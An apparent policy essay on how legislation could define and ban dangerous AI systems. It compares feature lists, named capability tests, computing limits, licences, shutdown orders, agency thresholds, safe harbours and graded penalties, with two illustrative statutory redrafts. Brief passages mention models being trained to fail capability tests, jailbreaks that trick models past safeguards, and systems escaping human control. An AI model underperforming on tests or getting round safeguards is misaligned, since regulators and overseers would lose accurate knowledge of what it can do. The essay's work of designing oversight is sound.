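The US ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, shows how a precise list can fail to cover what it was meant to ban. Congress banned some guns by name and others by their features. A semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine was illegal if it had at least two features from a list that included a folding stock, a pistol grip and a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed some of the features and sold very similar rifles legally.

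A LessWrong commenter called much of the ban "aesthetic", because it left more powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles legal. The commenter thought the ten-round limit on new magazines made more sense, since people may be able to tackle a gunman who has to reload. But magazines made before the ban stayed legal. Christopher Koper, who assessed the ban for the Justice Department in 2004, concluded that renewing it would have at best a small effect on gun violence, partly because of evasion but also because criminals had seldom used the banned guns even before the ban.

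Another commenter had cited the same law to argue that campaigners can ask for a ban in a few words and leave the details to others. The lawyer didn't object to short slogans but replied that somebody still had to write the list, and that campaigners need an answer when a legislator asks what should be on it.

A list of AI traits could fail in the same way. If Congress banned long-term memory, for example, a developer could have its model keep notes instead. A list works better if it names the abilities that cause the harm, such as breaking into well-defended networks.

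### Named tests

Congress could also name the test that proves a banned ability. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, named tests in a model bill it published in April 2024. As Mowshowitz explains in *RTFB*, developers of models trained with at least 10^24 operations would have to test them every month. If a model scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and get a permit.

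A developer can easily tell whether its model has scored 80%. But AI companies have since raised scores on many benchmarks from that period to nearly 100%, so a threshold that only the most advanced models once met may now cover ordinary ones.

A developer could also train a dangerous model to fail the test. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

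Secret questions are harder to cheat on, but a developer cannot check its model against a test it has never seen. Driving tests are a compromise. Learners know the skills and the marking scheme but not the route, and they take the test before they are allowed to drive alone. An AI agency could likewise publish sample questions and the pass mark, and test each model before release.

The testers also need to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill (text on congress.wiki) would require government testers to match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques they expect in the real world. Jailbreaking means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

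### Computing limits and "verifiably incapable" systems

Computing limits give the best advance notice but correspond only loosely to the danger. The lawyer feared that policymakers would choose them because they are easy to measure. A commenter replied that most proposals for a ban already limit computing or chips. The lawyer conceded this and agreed that a limit on chips, though imperfect, was at least workable.

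Another commenter proposed treating every system as AGI unless it was "verifiably incapable". A system could count as incapable if it was trained only on narrow data, such as protein structures, used little computing for certain kinds of training, or had official approval. A critic compared this to defining a nuclear weapon as anything not verifiably free of nuclear material, which would include a glass of tap water.

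If being AGI is an element of the crime, the prosecution must prove it, and Congress cannot make the defendant prove the opposite. Congress can get nearly the same result by requiring permission. For example, it is illegal to sell a new medicine in the United States without Food and Drug Administration approval, and prosecutors do not have to show that the medicine is dangerous.

### Licences and orders

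If the crime is operating without a licence, a developer can easily know whether it has one but may not know whether it will get one. The Center for AI Policy's bill would require separate permits for hardware, training, keeping the model weights and deployment, with new applications for substantial changes. Developers of systems such as self-driving cars and weather forecasting could use a form of less than two pages.

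Officials would score the other applications, partly on the applicant's reputation. Mowshowitz worried that they could use this discretion to refuse a company they disliked. But he also thought companies would find ways round purely technical rules, so stopping determined evaders would require much stricter rules for everyone. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

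A licensing law also has to specify who needs a licence. If it uses a computing limit, developers can evade the law by staying just below that limit.

Congress could instead let officials examine a particular system and order its developer to shut it down. The developer would commit a crime only by refusing, so the jury would not have to decide whether the system was superintelligent. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld Albert Yakus's conviction for selling beef above a wartime price limit, although he could not challenge the limit at his trial. He had been free to challenge it earlier, in a special court.

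The law would still need a clear standard for issuing the orders. In *Morales*, the Supreme Court struck down Chicago's loitering law, which also punished people for disobeying orders, because it lacked such a standard.

### A standard that an agency makes precise

Congress could ban systems that pose a serious risk of escaping human control, and direct an agency to publish the exact thresholds. Developers would know the current thresholds, and the agency could adjust them as the technology changed. The agency could not punish anyone for crossing a new threshold before it was set, so a company that heard a stricter rule was coming might rush to finish its model.

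The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives the Secretary of Energy a limited version of this power. According to congressdocket, which summarises bills, the Secretary could propose a replacement for the limit of 10^26 operations, but Congress would have to approve it. This prevents an official from rewriting the law alone, but changing the limit could be nearly as slow as passing a new law.

The Center for AI Policy's bill would have the agency review its thresholds by 1 September each year and fix any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz objected that the agency should also have to remove thresholds that were no longer necessary.

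| Method | Can a developer know in advance? | Does the line follow the danger? | How could a company evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing limit | Yes, before training | Loosely | Stay just below it or train more efficiently |
| Listed abilities with a named test | Only roughly before training | Well, if the test measures harmful abilities | Train the model to fail |
| Crime of operating without a licence | Yes, though not whether it will get one | Depends on the regulator | Stay below the size that needs a licence |
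| Crime of defying an order | Yes, once the order arrives | Well, for systems that officials have examined | Hide the system |
| Standard with thresholds set by an agency | Yes, until the agency changes them | Well, if the agency keeps up | Finish before a new rule takes effect |

### Safe harbours and advance rulings

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from punishment if they meet certain conditions. Congress could, for example, exempt models trained with fewer than 10^23 operations from the precursor ban. This would protect people who build poker programs or spam filters, as well as most students.

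The exemption would become riskier over time. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall to 1/64 of today's level in four years. A model trained with 10^23 operations would then be as capable as one trained with 6.4 × 10^24 today, which is not far below the limit that triggers the pause in S. 5493.

Another safe harbour could protect developers who test their models and report what they find. If a company discovered a banned ability, shut the model down and told the agency within 72 hours, prosecutors could not charge it for building the model. That would largely remove the incentive not to test. To stop companies from risking a dangerous training run and then reporting the result to avoid charges, Congress could withhold protection from anyone who had expected the ability to appear.

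Advance rulings would help developers who are unsure whether a plan is legal. Under US bribery law, a company can already ask the Justice Department whether a planned payment abroad would be legal, and the department has to answer within 30 days of receiving the information it needs. If the answer is yes, a court will presume that the payment was legal unless prosecutors show otherwise. Companies have used the procedure only a few dozen times since 1980, perhaps because they don't like telling prosecutors about doubtful plans.

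Officials could approve the training plan on condition that the company runs certain tests during training and stops if the model reaches a specified score, since they could not rule on the abilities of a model that does not exist yet.

### Penalties that rise with knowledge and danger

Sanders and Casar's summary sets the same 20-year maximum for every violation. The Clean Water Act, a US pollution law, has a more gradual scale:

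| Violation | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|
| No proof of a guilty mental state | Civil fine |
| Negligent | 1 year in prison |
| Knowing | 3 years |
| Knowing, and aware of putting someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 15 years |

An AI law could use a similar scale. A company that missed a required test would pay a fine. Someone who knowingly trained a large model without a licence might face two or three years in prison. Congress could reserve the 20-year maximum for people who kept running a system after learning that it could cause a catastrophe, and dissolution for companies that repeatedly defied orders. Developers would then have less reason to abandon lawful work near the legal limit, and those who had already broken the law would have a reason to stop.

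The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not work this way, even though it only imposes fines. Its minimum of $1 million a day would apply equally to a company that handed over some documents late and one that hid a dangerous model.

### Two illustrative redrafts

The two versions below replace the "match or exceed" clause in Sanders and Casar's September summary. They are only illustrations, and no legislator has proposed them. The first sets a high threshold and names the people to compare the system with:

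> *Illustration A.* "Artificial superintelligence" means an AI system that, in the Department's published tests, outperforms at least 99% of qualified practitioners in at least 80 of the 100 fields listed in Schedule 1. The system may use any tools that its developer supplies.

This wording would end arguments about who "human" refers to and how broad "a broad range" is. It also fits the ordinary meaning of superintelligence much better. Models A and B from the earlier examples would both be legal, because they outperform even the median professional in only 45 and 60 domains.

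The tests would be expensive. To be 95% sure of including even one person from the top 1% of a field, testers would need 299 people:

1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95

For 100 fields, that is about 30,000 people. Illustration A would also not cover a system that was good only at hacking, however dangerous it was. A developer could keep a far more general system legal by making it bad at 21 harmless subjects, such as poetry and chess. The summary's phrase about easy modification would have covered that system.

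The second version keeps the low threshold but delays the crime:

> *Illustration B.* "Artificial superintelligence" means an AI system that the Department has found, in a written order to its developer, to match or exceed the median qualified practitioner in more than half of the fields listed in Schedule 1. A person commits an offence if they know of the order and knowingly continue to train, run or supply the system more than 72 hours after the developer receives the order.

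This version counts the domains where a model equals the median professional as well as those where it outperforms them. Model A outperforms the median professional in 45 domains and equals them in 20, for a total of 65. Model B's total is 75. The Department could issue orders against both, so the sponsors could still act early. Nobody would go to prison because a training run had a surprising result. The tests would also need far fewer people, since a median is much easier to estimate than the top 1%.

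However, a company that hid its model would never receive an order, so Congress would also have to require developers to register large training runs and punish those who did not. A system might do serious damage before officials had finished testing it. The Department could also order a developer to shut down a product that millions of people relied on, or target a company that the president disliked, so developers would need a quick way to appeal to a court.

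Congress could combine the two versions, with up to 20 years in prison for knowingly building the system in Illustration A and a much shorter maximum for defying an order under Illustration B.
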